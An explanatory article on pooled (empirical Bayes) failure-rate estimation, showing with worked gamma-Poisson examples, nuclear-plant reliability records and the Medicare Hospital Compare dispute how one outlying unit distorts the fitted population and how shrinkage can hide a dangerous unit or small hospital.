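# Outlying units in pooled failure-rate estimates: diagnostics, heavy-tailed populations and mixture populations

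## How pooled failure-rate estimates work

Pooled failure-rate estimation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how often something fails when each record is short. Reliability engineers apply it to pumps and valves in nuclear plants, insurers apply it to drivers, and an AI developer who has seen two failures in a few thousand test runs could also use it. Each item in the group, such as a pump or a driver, is called a unit. For each unit, the analyst has a count of failures, x, and an exposure, T, which is the operating time (or the number of demands or test runs) in which they occurred. The analyst estimates the unit's true failure rate, λ, from its own record and those of similar units. This helps when the units are in fact similar, but it can mislead when one differs from the rest.

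### Why a raw rate is unreliable

The usual starting point is that failures arrive independently of one another and at a constant rate. The count over an exposure T then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT:

P(x failures) = e^(−λT) (λT)^x / x!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the typical relative error of a count is 1/√(λT). A unit with 100 expected failures will usually show a count within 10% or so of that figure. With two expected failures the typical error is about 70%. (For failures per demand or per test run the exact distribution is the binomial, but the Poisson is a close substitute when failures are rare.)

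A unit's raw rate is x/T, its failures divided by its exposure, with no pooling. Three failures in ten years give a raw rate of 0.3 a year, but the 90% confidence interval from that record alone runs from about 0.08 to 0.78. A unit with no failures has a raw rate of zero, which is not a credible estimate of its true rate.

Raw failure rates can be unreliable when they are based on very few failures. *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh, 1986), a report for the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists pump records from the Farley 1 nuclear plant. One system failed once in 15,720 hours and another failed once in 1,048 hours, so their raw rates differ by a factor of fifteen even though each is based on a single failure.

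### Separate rates, one common rate, or something between

Partial pooling gives each unit its own failure-rate estimate, moved part of the way from its raw rate toward the centre of the group. How far it moves depends partly on the data. An analyst with many short records could instead use each unit's raw rate, or divide total failures by total exposure and use that one rate for every unit. *Hierarchical models*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, describes both alternatives as bad strategies, because separate estimates are unreliable for units with very little data and a single common estimate ignores real differences.

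Using one common rate for all units, or a separate rate for each, is sometimes reasonable. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh saw little harm in a common rate when all the units seem to fail about equally often, and preferred individual rates when the evidence shows considerable differences. Idaho National Laboratory, whose RADS software fits these models to nuclear-plant records, regards separate analysis as reasonable when there are only two plants, or when one plant is clearly different from all the rest. It also warns that, in practice, removing one outlier often leaves another, and removing that one may expose a third. At that point, modeling the variation between plants is simpler than continuing to make exceptions.

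In many real data sets, the spread in raw rates reflects both real differences between units and chance. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh also reproduced a classic record of air-conditioner failures on 13 Boeing 720 aircraft. The raw rates run from 3.2 to 16.8 failures per thousand hours, and the differences are significant at about the 2% level in a likelihood-ratio test. The aircraft probably differ, but chance must account for part of the spread.

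### The gamma-Poisson model

Partial pooling needs a description of how the true rates vary from unit to unit. This is the population distribution, and the model supposes that each unit's λ is a draw from it. The most common choice for failure rates is the gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, whose density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ)

It has mean α/β and variance α/β², where α and β are the hyperparameters. Because T is measured in units of time, β is too.

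Now suppose a unit has x failures in exposure T. As a function of λ, the Poisson probability of that record is proportional to λ^x e^(−λT). Bayes' rule says to multiply this by the population density, and the product is

λ^(x+α−1) e^(−(T+β)λ)

which is again a gamma density, with shape x+α and rate T+β. The mean of this posterior distribution is the pooled estimate:

pooled estimate = (x + α) / (T + β)

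In effect the population contributes α failures in β years of imaginary operation, and the analyst adds the unit's own record to them. (Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh use the two Greek letters the other way round, so that their formula has β on top.)

A little algebra turns the same expression into a weighted average:

pooled estimate = [T/(T+β)] × (x/T) + [β/(T+β)] × (α/β)

The first term contains the unit's raw rate, and the second contains the population mean. The fraction β/(T+β) is the population weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the population. Shrinkage is the resulting movement of the estimate from the raw rate toward the population mean. *Rgbp* (2016), the paper behind an R package for such models, uses the gamma-Poisson pairing partly because its posterior means are linear in this way, which keeps the computation simple.

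From here on, the worked example uses a population with α = 2 and β = 20 years. The mean rate is 0.1 failures a year, and 90% of units have true rates between about 0.02 and 0.24. The table shows a unit whose raw rate stays at 0.3 a year as its record grows.

| Exposure (years) | Failures | Raw rate | Population weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
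| 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 180 | 54 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.280 |

After ten years, the unit's own record has a third of the weight in the estimate. After 20 years, when T equals β, the record and the population have equal weight. Pooling makes estimates from short records much more precise. For three failures in ten years, it narrows the 90% interval from 0.08–0.78 to 0.07–0.31. All of this extra precision depends on the assumption that the unit came from this population.

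The population weight depends only on T and β, not on the number of failures. The estimate for a unit with twenty failures in ten years therefore moves two-thirds of the way from the unit's observed rate to the population mean, the same fraction as for a unit with two. This causes most of the model's problems with outlying units.

*Empirical Bayes*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, applies the formula to one year of claims by 9,461 motor policyholders, of whom 7,840 made none. With a fitted gamma population, the formula predicts 0.164 claims in the following year for a driver with no claims and 1.34 for a driver with five. The second prediction is well below five because the population gets about 77% of the weight after one year of exposure. An alternative formula that assumes no shape for the population predicts 6.00 claims for drivers with five but only 1.75 for drivers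 with six, because each of those groups contains just four people. The gamma curve smooths out such jumps, but it assumes that the extreme drivers follow the same pattern as the rest.

### Where α and β come from

In the example, α and β are given, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same units whose failure rates are in question. There are two common ways to do this.

Empirical Bayes estimates α and β from all the units together, then treats the estimates as the true values. The quickest version matches moments, using the average raw rate, m, as the population mean. The variance of the raw rates includes Poisson noise as well as the real variation between units, so the analyst subtracts that noise (m times the average of 1/T) to get the population variance, v. Then β = m/v and α = m²/v. For example, a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.005 give β = 20 and α = 2.

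By this calculation, chance accounts for more than half of the spread in the raw rates of the 13 aircraft. The estimate of β is roughly 1,700 hours, which raises the estimated rate for the aircraft with the lowest raw rate (two failures in 623 hours) from 3.2 to about 8.4 failures per thousand hours. The estimate for the aircraft with the highest raw rate (30 failures in 1,788 hours) changes less, from 16.8 to about 13.7, because its record is longer. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh recommended moment matching for quick appraisals and expected better results from maximum likelihood, the method that RADS uses.

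When the units' failure counts vary no more than Poisson noise alone would produce, the maximum-likelihood search pushes β toward infinity, the population weight approaches 1, and the model reduces to a single common rate. Idaho National Laboratory's RADS stops the search once β exceeds the total exposure in the data set, because a larger β would give individual plants shorter intervals than pooling all the data would. When β is close to zero, each unit's estimate is almost exactly its raw rate.

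The second method, hierarchical or two-stage Bayes, gives α and β a prior distribution and carries the uncertainty about them into each unit's estimate. Plain empirical Bayes ignores that uncertainty, so its intervals are somewhat too narrow. RADS applies Kass and Steffey's correction, which widens the intervals without changing the plant-specific means.

### Exchangeability

Exchangeability justifies drawing every λ from one population. It is the judgement that nothing known about the units before seeing the data gives a reason to expect a higher rate from one unit than from another. Formally, the joint probability distribution of the rates stays the same however the units' labels are shuffled.

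Units can be exchangeable even when their failure rates differ. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to an exchangeable model for schools because schools plainly differ, as do their students. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, answers that he had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". An engineer may be certain that thirty pumps have thirty different failure rates but have no idea which pump is the worst, and in that case the pumps are exchangeable. Kempthorne's objection keeps some force when the records show which schools differ and how, and the post agrees that subject knowledge of this sort belongs in the model.

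There are established ways to account for known differences between units. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, describes partial exchangeability, a refinement for experiments that are related but not interchangeable, which leads to hierarchical models. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh suggested a regression on operating conditions such as temperature, vibration and maintenance quality. Units would then be exchangeable only after allowing for those conditions.

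Exchangeability supports using some common population distribution but does not determine its shape. Choosing a gamma distribution is an extra assumption, made mostly for convenience. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found no fundamental justification for it, or for the main alternative they tried, a log-Student t distribution, which allows more extreme rates. They also noted that neither distribution can represent a population with several peaks.

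### What counts as an outlying unit

An outlying unit is one whose true failure rate did not come from the population distribution that describes the other units. The worked example contains one such unit, with a true rate of 1 failure a year, ten times the population mean. Its expected number of failures over five years is 5, compared with 0.5 for a typical unit. Under the gamma population with α = 2 and β = 20, a rate of 1 or more has a probability of about 4 in 100 million, so it is unreasonable to treat this unit as an extreme draw from that population.

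The definition concerns the true rate, which nobody observes, and several other situations produce similar-looking data.

A unit with an ordinary true failure rate can have a high raw rate by chance. If thirty units all have a true rate of 0.1 failures per year and each is observed for ten years, each has an 8% chance of three or more failures. Two or three of the thirty should therefore have raw rates of 0.3 or higher. Shrinkage is designed for this case, and it correctly pulls those estimates back toward 0.1.

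A recording error can also make a unit look like an outlier. If a clerk enters one year of exposure instead of ten, a unit with a single failure has a raw rate of 1 a year, the same as the true rate of the outlying unit in the example. Choosing a different population distribution cannot substitute for correcting the record.

Some units have a known reason to differ, such as a pump that handles seawater in a group that otherwise handles fresh water. This pump's rate also comes from a different process, but the analyst knew about the seawater before counting any failures. The pump was therefore never exchangeable with the others, and it needs its own group or a regression term from the start. An outlying unit, as the term is used here, differs for a reason the analyst didn't know beforehand. If an investigation later finds the cause, the analyst can model the difference directly.

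Units can be exchangeable even if one is an outlier. If an engineer suspects that one pump in thirty is defective but cannot say which, the thirty are still exchangeable. The gamma distribution is the wrong shape for this population because it does not allow for the defective pump. Some remedies therefore keep the pooling and change the population distribution. A contamination model, for instance, adds a broad component with a small weight for units that do not belong to the main population.

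If the unit with a true rate of 1 a year is left in an ordinary gamma-Poisson analysis, its failures enter the calculation of α and β and so distort the estimates for all the other units. Its own estimate moves toward 0.1 a year, as the other estimates do, and the group's good record can hide how dangerous the unit is.

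## How one outlying unit changes the estimates for the others

An outlying unit can affect the other units' estimates only through α and β. In a small group, a single bad record can change both a great deal.

### The moment equations

Written out for N units with raw rates r and exposures T, moment matching is:

m = average of r

V = s² − m × (average of 1/T)

α = m²/V and β = m/V

Here V is the population variance, and s² is the sample variance of the raw rates, which is the sum of their squared distances from m divided by N − 1. The term subtracted from s² is the Poisson part.

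A unit far from the others raises m in proportion to its distance but raises s² roughly in proportion to the square of that distance, so V grows faster than m. As a result, β shrinks, and so does every unit's population weight, β/(T+β).

### Ten units worked through

Suppose nine units have each run for ten years, with 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4 failures. The average raw rate is 0.1 a year and s² is 0.0175. The Poisson part is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which leaves V = 0.0075. Adding a tenth unit with 10 failures in ten years raises the average to 0.19 and s² to 0.0966. The Poisson part rises only to 0.019, so V increases to 0.0776, about ten times its previous value.

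| | Nine units | With the tenth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean, m (per year) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Population variance, V | 0.0075 | 0.0776 |
| α | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| β (years) | 13.3 | 2.45 |
| Population weight | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Estimate for a unit with no failures | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| Estimate for a unit with one failure | 0.100 | 0.118 |
| Estimate for the unit with two failures | 0.143 | 0.198 |
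| Estimate for the unit with four failures | 0.229 | 0.359 |
| Mean for a brand-new unit | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The estimate for the four-failure unit has risen by more than half and the estimates for the four clean units have fallen by a third, although none of the original nine records has changed. Pooling now does little for this group, because 80% of each unit's estimate comes from its own short record.

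The new unit has no record of its own, so the outlier has its full effect on that unit's estimate. The mean nearly doubles, and the 95th percentile rises from 0.27 to 0.75 failures a year, while the 5th percentile falls from about 0.01 to 0.0005. The fitted gamma therefore implies that one new unit in twenty would fail less than once in 2,000 years. Ten years of data on each of ten units cannot support that claim. It results from the shape of the gamma distribution, which can only extend to a rate of 1 a year, while keeping its mean at 0.19, by concentrating probability near zero.

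Maximum likelihood is a better way to fit the model, but it helps only a little. On the same counts, it lowers the population weight from 0.63 to 0.23 and the clean units' estimate from 0.063 to 0.044.

Maximum likelihood does have an advantage when exposures differ, because the moment equations above count every raw rate equally, however short its record. If the tenth unit had one failure in a single year, its raw rate would again be 1, and the population weight for the ten-year units would still drop to 0.24. An ordinary unit with a true rate of 0.1 has about a 10% chance of failing in its first year, so with this version of moment matching, one chance failure can change the estimates almost as much as a real outlier does.

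### Why the good units look better

For a unit with no failures, the pooled estimate is the population weight times the population mean. The tenth unit nearly doubles the mean, from 0.10 to 0.19, but cuts the weight to about a third, so the estimate falls.

Among the original nine units, the rates appear fairly similar, so a unit with no failures in ten years could easily have been lucky, and its estimated rate stays above half the group's mean. Adding the tenth unit widens the estimated spread of rates. Large differences between units then seem normal, and ten years without a failure look like evidence of a very good unit. The unit with four failures also looks worse, because bad luck no longer seems a likely explanation for its record.

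The tenth unit can raise or lower the estimate for the clean units, depending on how many failures it has. With 3 failures, it would raise their estimate from 0.057 to 0.074, as one would expect from a worse group average. The effect reverses somewhere between 5 and 6 failures, and with 20 failures the clean units' estimate drops to 0.022. As the tenth unit's failure count grows without limit, α approaches 1/N and β approaches zero, so a clean unit's estimate approaches 1/(N × T), or 0.01 a year here.

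The drop in the posterior mean overstates how much an analyst's view of a clean unit should change. The upper 95% limit on the unit's failure rate falls only from 0.155 to 0.147 a year. A risk model that uses only the posterior mean would include all of the false improvement.

Real failure records from the pumps at the Farley 1 nuclear plant show similar stretching, although a mixture of two kinds of pump caused it. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found such a large spread between the ten pump systems that the estimates stayed close to the raw rates even for systems with little operating time. Four systems ran continuously. The other six ran intermittently or were on standby, and failed more often per hour. When they fitted the two groups separately, the estimates within each group became much more consistent.

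Evidence from a larger set of plants suggests that moment matching is fragile with sparse data, though it does not show that outliers are the reason. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimated failure rates for five types of component at US nuclear plants from 1998–2000 records, then compared the estimates with each plant's record for 2001–2015. Moment matching and the plants' raw rates both fell in the middle group for accuracy. A single industry-wide rate was among the three most accurate methods, even though a chi-square test had firmly rejected a common rate for all plants. Three years of data may be too little to estimate the spread between plants well.

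### Unusually good units and missing reports

An outlier can also have an unusually low failure rate. Suppose nine units have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 9 and 10 failures in ten years each, and a tenth has none. Including the tenth unit lowers the population mean from 0.50 to 0.45 failures per year and the population weight from 0.56 to 0.43. The estimate for the one-failure unit drops from 0.32 to 0.25, while the estimate for the ten-failure unit rises from 0.72 to 0.76.

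These shifts are smaller than in the first example because a failure rate cannot go below zero. In a group of ten, one unit with no failures can lower the average by at most a tenth, whereas a bad unit can raise it without limit. An unusually good unit has more effect in a lognormal population, where distance depends on ratios. A unit with a tenth of the others' failure rate then increases the estimated spread as much as one with ten times their rate.

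Under-reporting can have a different effect, because the missing failures may belong to a unit with a truly high failure rate. Suppose that, among the original nine units, the one with four failures reports only two. The average falls to 0.078 and s² falls to 0.0069. The Poisson part is now 0.0078, which is more than the whole observed variance, so V comes out negative and the analyst sees no evidence that the units differ. The analyst would then usually give all nine units the common rate of 0.078. The under-reporting unit's estimate drops from 0.23 to 0.078, and the estimate for the unit that correctly reported two failures drops from 0.14 to 0.078. The estimate for a new unit also falls.

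Data checks catch some reporting errors. The Centralized Reliability and Events Data Base (ZEDB), which holds component records from 19 nuclear plants in Germany and two in the Netherlands and Switzerland, runs automatic consistency tests on each submission. Staff then review the submission and send questionable entries back to the plant (Becker, Camarinopoulos and colleagues, 2016, *ZEDB Data Base*). This should work well for entries that look wrong, but it is less clear how it would reveal a failure that nobody entered or one that a plant wrongly classed as non-critical. The misclassified failure would be left out of the rate estimate, because ZEDB counts only critical failures.

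### The ZEDB transformer example

ZEDB's generator transformers show how much assuming a common rate can matter. They failed nine times in 4.83 million hours across 15 plants. Becker and colleagues analysed these records twice, once with a single rate for every plant and once with a hierarchical (two-stage) model that lets the rate vary between plants.

| Failures per million hours | 5% point | Median | 95% point | Mean |
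|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common rate | 1.05 | 1.90 | 3.12 | 1.97 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.34 | 1.45 | 5.74 | 2.17 |

The means differ by only 10%, but the upper end of the interval is three times the lower end under the common rate and 17 times the lower end under the hierarchical model. Becker and colleagues expected at most one of the 15 plants to lie outside the common-rate interval, but two did. They concluded that the hierarchical model's wider interval was more realistic.

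That conclusion is reasonable, but the two plants are weak support for it. Nine failures across 15 plants is an average of 0.6 each, so one extra failure can make a plant look unusual. The common-rate interval describes uncertainty about a shared rate, so there is no strong reason to expect nearly all individual plants' results to fall inside it. Any real differences between plants would widen the hierarchical interval, but some of its width probably comes from estimating the population from only nine failures.

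If one or two transformers really are outliers, they have widened the interval for everyone who uses the result. Becker and colleagues recommend ZEDB's generic distributions as a starting point for plants with no record of their own. Such plants are in the same position as the brand-new unit in the worked example. ZEDB's final evaluation covers experience up to December 2013, and no further updates are planned, so later data will not dilute an outlier's influence. About a quarter of ZEDB's component populations contain no failures, and another 47% contain one to nine. In a population with only one failure, a second roughly doubles the mean.

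### Leaving the plant of interest out of the first stage

To estimate the rate at a particular plant, ZEDB leaves that plant out of the first stage. The analyst learns about the population from all the other plants, then updates the result with that plant's own record.

This avoids using the same data twice. In ordinary empirical Bayes, a plant's failures help to set α and β, and then enter again as x in (x + α)/(T + β). A plant with no failures therefore lowers the estimated population rates, and its record then lowers its own estimate a second time. In *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* (2003), Bunea, Cooke and colleagues criticized J. K. Vaurio's 1987 moment-matching method for this. In one of their tests, five plants had five failures each in 10,000 hours and the plant of interest had none. They reported an estimate for that plant of 0.58 failures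 per 10,000 hours from Vaurio's method and 1.30 from their own two-stage model, and suggested that using the data twice might contribute to the difference.

The size of that gap is hard to interpret, because for those six counts the moment equations above give V = 0 and therefore a common rate of about 4.2 per 10,000 hours for every plant, well above both published figures. The objection to double use is sound in principle, but this comparison does not show how much double use matters.

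When a plant is left out of the first stage, its record still enters its own estimate. *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003), a review of ZEDB's method, derives the plant's posterior distribution from the joint model for all plants. For each possible pair of hyperparameters, the calculation multiplies the Poisson probability of the plant's own record by the population density at the rate in question and by the support that the other plants' records and the prior give to that pair. The posterior is proportional to the sum of these products over all pairs, and each plant's record is used once.

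The other plants' records affect the estimate for the plant of interest only through the hyperparameters, α and β. If an analyst knew α and β for certain, the other records would make no difference. In practice nobody does, so an outlier among the other plants distorts the first stage just as it distorts an ordinary fit.

In the ten-unit example, leaving the unit of interest out when setting α and β removes only a small part of the distortion caused by the outlier. When a clean unit's own record is included, its estimate is 0.037 a year. Applying the moment equations to only the other nine units, including the outlier, raises the estimate to 0.043. Leaving out the outlier as well raises it to 0.069.

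The outlier still affects the first stage, which estimates the population, even when records are longer. Bunea and colleagues point out in their review that more operating time makes each plant's rate clearer but does not add plants, so a group of ten still provides at most ten rates from which to estimate the population. More operating time does help each plant by giving its own record more weight in its estimate.

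In the first stage, the bad unit's record helps to set α and β for every unit except itself. If it were also used for the bad unit's own estimate, it would widen the fitted population enough to keep that estimate at 0.84 a year. With α and β from the other nine units alone, the estimate is 0.49, less than half the unit's raw rate of 1. The same kind of fit can also serve as a test, by predicting a unit's failures from the other units' records.

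## How pooling can hide a dangerous unit

The outlying unit in the running example has a true rate of 1 failure a year, while the population of ordinary units has a mean of 0.1. Suppose the unit fails twice in its first two years. Its raw rate is then 1 a year, which happens to be exactly right. With α = 2 and β = 20, the pooled estimate is

(2 + 2) / (2 + 20) = 4/22 ≈ 0.18 failures a year

or less than a fifth of the true rate. Here α and β stay at their values for the ordinary units, so none of this error comes from the outlier's effect on the fitted population.

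The analyst cannot see the problem from the interval around the estimate, which runs from 0.06 to 0.35 at the 90% level. The posterior probability of a rate of 1 or more is about 6 in 10 million. A 90% confidence interval based only on the unit's own record would be very wide, from 0.18 to 3.1, but it would contain the true rate.

### How long the error lasts

If the unit keeps failing once a year, it has T failures after T years, and its pooled estimate is (T + 2)/(T + 20) failures a year. The estimate takes 16 years to reach 0.5, half the true rate.

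| Years (and failures) | Population weight | Pooled estimate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 160 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

The upper limit stays below the true rate for about 110 years, longer than most machines will ever run.

After two years, an estimate of 0.18 is still defensible, because most units with two or more failures by then would be ordinary ones that had been unlucky. About 2% of units from the gamma population would have that many, so a group of thirty ordinary units has an even chance of including at least one. By ten years, bad luck is a much less plausible explanation, because fewer than one ordinary unit in 7,000 would have ten failures. The estimate still gives two-thirds of the weight to the population.

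Pooling can also rank units in the wrong order. A unit with six failures in 20 years has a pooled estimate of 0.20 failures per year, slightly above the outlying unit's 0.18 after two years. An inspector following the pooled estimates would visit the 20-year unit first, although the outlying unit has failed more than three times as often per year.

### Why short records hide the most

After two years, the estimate puts 91% of its weight on the population mean, however many times the unit has failed. Even a unit with 20 failures, a raw rate of 10 per year, would have an estimated rate of only 1 per year.

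The units that most need watching often have short records. A newly installed pump has little exposure, and so does a newly released AI system with few test runs. A unit that fails often may also have little exposure, because it spends much of its time under repair or its operators retire it early.

Pooling can hide an unusual unit for longer when the other units are more alike. If the other units' true rates had the same mean but half the variance, α would be 4 and β would be 40. The estimate after two failures in two years would then drop from 0.18 to 0.14, and it would take 32 years to reach 0.5.

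### Total error and individual error

Pooling reduces the total error over a group, and a large error on one unit can be an acceptable price for that. Take a unit with true rate λ, and write w for the population weight and m for the population mean. The expected squared error of its raw rate is λ/T. The expected squared error of its pooled estimate is

(1 − w)² × λ/T + w² × (λ − m)²

The first term is random noise, which pooling reduces. The second is the squared bias from pulling the estimate toward m. For an ordinary unit with a short record, the reduction in noise is usually much larger than the added squared bias.

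The table applies this to 29 ordinary units and one outlying unit, each with two years of exposure.

| Expected squared error after two years | Raw rates | Pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary unit | 0.050 | 0.0045 |
| Outlying unit | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Total for all 30 units | 1.95 | 0.81 |

Pooling cuts the total error by more than half but makes the outlying unit's estimate worse. That unit accounts for over 80% of the remaining error.

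The raw rate and the pooled estimate have fairly similar squared errors, 0.50 and 0.67, but the raw rate is noisy and can miss in either direction, while the pooled estimate is almost always far too low. For the pooled estimate to reach 0.5 after two years, the unit would need at least nine failures, and the chance of that is about 1 in 4,000.

With ten years of exposure, pooling no longer lowers the group's total expected squared error but raises it, from 0.39 for the raw rates to 0.47. The raw rates are fairly accurate by then, so pooling improves the ordinary units' estimates only a little, while the outlying unit's pooled estimate still has a large bias. It would take the gains from 41 ordinary units to offset the outlier's added error, compared with four at two years.

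The same formula shows which units benefit. Pooling lowers a unit's expected squared error when

(λ − m)² < λ × (1/T + 2/β)

In the example, this covers true rates from about 0.013 to 0.79 a year with two years of exposure, and from 0.027 to 0.37 with ten. Pooling can therefore handle quite large differences between units when records are short. It also worsens the estimates for some very good units by pulling them up.

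Charles Stein's 1955 result, the classic mathematical argument for shrinkage, also concerns total error. For three or more normally distributed averages with equal variances, some shrinkage estimator always has a lower total expected squared error than the raw averages. Hill, Heger and Koen (1984) extended the approach to Poisson failure counts with unequal exposures in *The Application of Stein and Related Parametric Empirical Bayes Estimators*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They found that pooling could do significantly better than raw rates if the analyst could combine the errors for all units in one loss function, or if the true rates came from a common family of distributions.

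Someone responsible for a single plant has little reason to accept the first condition, and an outlying unit violates the second. Squared error also penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, although underestimating a dangerous machine's failure rate is the more serious mistake. One response is to use limited-translation estimators, which cap how far pooling can move any one estimate. The section on reporting rules covers them.

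### Evidence from US nuclear plants

The reactor study by Gribok and colleagues shows a similar trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy at each plant. They tried nine methods on the 1998–2000 records, counting only failures to keep running, and compared each method's estimates with the plants' raw rates for 2001–2015. They scored each method by its root mean squared error across plants.

The best method was nonparametric empirical Bayes, which estimates the population distribution from the failure counts without assuming a gamma or any other fixed shape. The other two leading methods were a James–Stein estimator and the single industry-wide rate. The errors of these three were sometimes about half those of the plants' own raw rates. The two methods that combined one plant's record with a vague prior did worst.

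Gribok and colleagues then compared the nonparametric method with the raw rates, plant by plant.

| Component | Plants | Plants where the raw rate was more accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator | 34 | 13 | 38% |
| Air handling unit | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Chiller unit | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| Motor-driven compressor | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Motor-driven pump | 99 | 33 | 33% |

The most accurate method overall was worse than no pooling in about a third of cases. Gribok and colleagues warned that the loss of accuracy could be particularly severe at an atypical plant with unusually frequent failures, and that nobody can tell in advance which estimates pooling will make worse. They recommended empirical or hierarchical Bayes for improving accuracy across all plants, but advised anyone interested in one plant to consider every available method. In a 2020 journal article that added simulated data,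 Gribok and colleagues again found that the improvement was uneven and not guaranteed for any given plant.

The warning about atypical plants is sound, because it follows from the bias term in the formula above. The counts in the table support it less strongly than they seem to, because they do not separate plants with high failure rates from the rest or give the size and direction of the errors. Even in a population without outliers, some pooled estimates would be further from the truth than the raw rates. In the running example, if a unit with no failures comes from the gamma population, there is a 26% chance that its raw rate of zero is closer to the truth than its pooled estimate.

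The later raw rates are also a poor stand-in for the true rates. The conference slides by Gribok and colleagues list 168 motor-driven pump failures in 2001–2015 across 95 plants (the paper's table has 99), or fewer than two per plant. With so few failures, the typical error in a plant's later raw rate is about 75%. If a plant had no failures in either period, its earlier raw rate also counts as a perfect prediction, although its true rate cannot be zero. This may have happened often, since in one comparison on the slides the raw rate was better at 38 plants, and only 13 of those had a nonzero rate.

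Pump reliability also seems to have improved between the two periods. The slides list 55 failures in 9.3 million running hours for 1998–2000 and 168 in 50.3 million for 2001–2015, so the overall rate fell from 5.9 to 3.3 per million hours. A fall that large helps any method whose early estimates were too low, including raw rates of zero. The study is good evidence that pooling does not help every plant, but much weaker evidence of how poorly pooling estimates the failure rate of a plant whose true rate is high.

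### Small hospitals and Medicare's Hospital Compare

The dispute over Hospital Compare produced better data on what pooling can hide. Hospital Compare was a website where Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, published hospitals' death rates within 30 days of a heart attack. Its model adjusted for each patient's age and medical history, then treated the remaining differences between hospitals as draws from a single normal distribution. The number of patients served as the exposure, so a hospital that treated few heart attacks got an adjusted rate close to the national average of about 15%.

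However, hospitals with few patients, and therefore little data, tend to have worse results than average. Ross, Normand, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions*, studied 734,972 heart-attack admissions at 4,128 hospitals and found that mortality was higher, on average, at hospitals that treated fewer patients.

In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) asked whether Medicare's model could give correct results under these conditions. Using claims for 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals, they compared the model's adjusted death rates with those from ordinary logistic regression. They concluded that the model underestimated the typically poorer performance of low-volume hospitals and should probably include hospital volume.

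#### The case for shrinkage

Medicare's administrators then paid for an outside review by a committee that the main North American statistical societies set up. The committee's white paper, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), defended the pooled model. One criticism was that the model masked the performance of small hospitals. The committee answered that estimates from a handful of patients are so unstable that the model has to move them further toward a target to get closer to hospitals' true performance. It considered large reductions in the reported differences appropriate when the true differences are small.

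Ash and colleagues defended the single national target less firmly. They gave top priority to evaluating targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics, so that a small rural hospital's estimate, for example, might move toward the average for small rural hospitals. They were more cautious about using volume, the number of patients with the condition. Low volume may cause poor results through lack of practice, but it may also indicate that the model has not adjusted properly for how sick the patients were. They thought volume from earlier years would probably be safe to use, but gave higher priority to other characteristics.

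The white paper also cites unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch that found the same trade-off as the thirty-unit example. Pooled estimates had lower squared error on average but higher error for centres with exceptional performance, and separate estimates were substantially better at detecting outlying centres. The committee replied that separate estimates have wider confidence intervals and recommended adding hospital characteristics to the pooled model.

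#### A test on groups of hospitals

George, Ročková, Rosenbaum, Silber and colleagues (2017) did much of the evaluation that the white paper had called for in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*. They fitted several models to two years of Medicare heart-attack records and checked the predictions against the next six months of records.

A prediction for one small hospital is nearly impossible to check because the hospital has so few patients. George and colleagues therefore checked small hospitals as a group, using the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals. Each had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years, and together they had 1,302 patients in the six-month test period. The researchers matched each patient to five similar patients at the highest-volume fifth of hospitals, then compared actual deaths with the models' predictions.

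| 30-day mortality | Lowest-volume hospitals | Matched patients at highest-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Hospital Compare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with hospital volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The actual difference was 8.5 percentage points, but Hospital Compare's model predicted only 1.5. About 68 more patients died at the small hospitals than the model predicted, whereas chance alone would typically cause an error of about 15 deaths. Letting the population mean vary with volume almost eliminated the error for small hospitals.

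The same check works for failure rates. Suppose fifty new units each have two years of exposure and a true rate of 0.3 per year, while α and β come from older units and are still 2 and 20. The new units should have about 30 failures between them, and the pooled estimates would then predict only 12 over the next two years. The difference would be obvious across all fifty units, but too small to notice in any one unit, where it is between 0.6 and 0.24 expected failures.

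George and colleagues classified a hospital's mortality as high if its 95% interval lay entirely above the national average. The Hospital Compare model classified all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest-volume quarter as average. A fuller model, which included volume, staffing, the ability to perform certain heart procedures, and an interaction between patient age and volume, classified 906 of them as high.

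George and colleagues have the stronger case on the choice of target. They agree with the committee that small hospitals' raw rates are too unstable to use alone, and they still shrink those rates, but they object to a target that was wrong for small hospitals. The hospitals' sizes were available before anyone counted deaths, so the hospitals were never exchangeable, and the model should have included size or something closely related to it.

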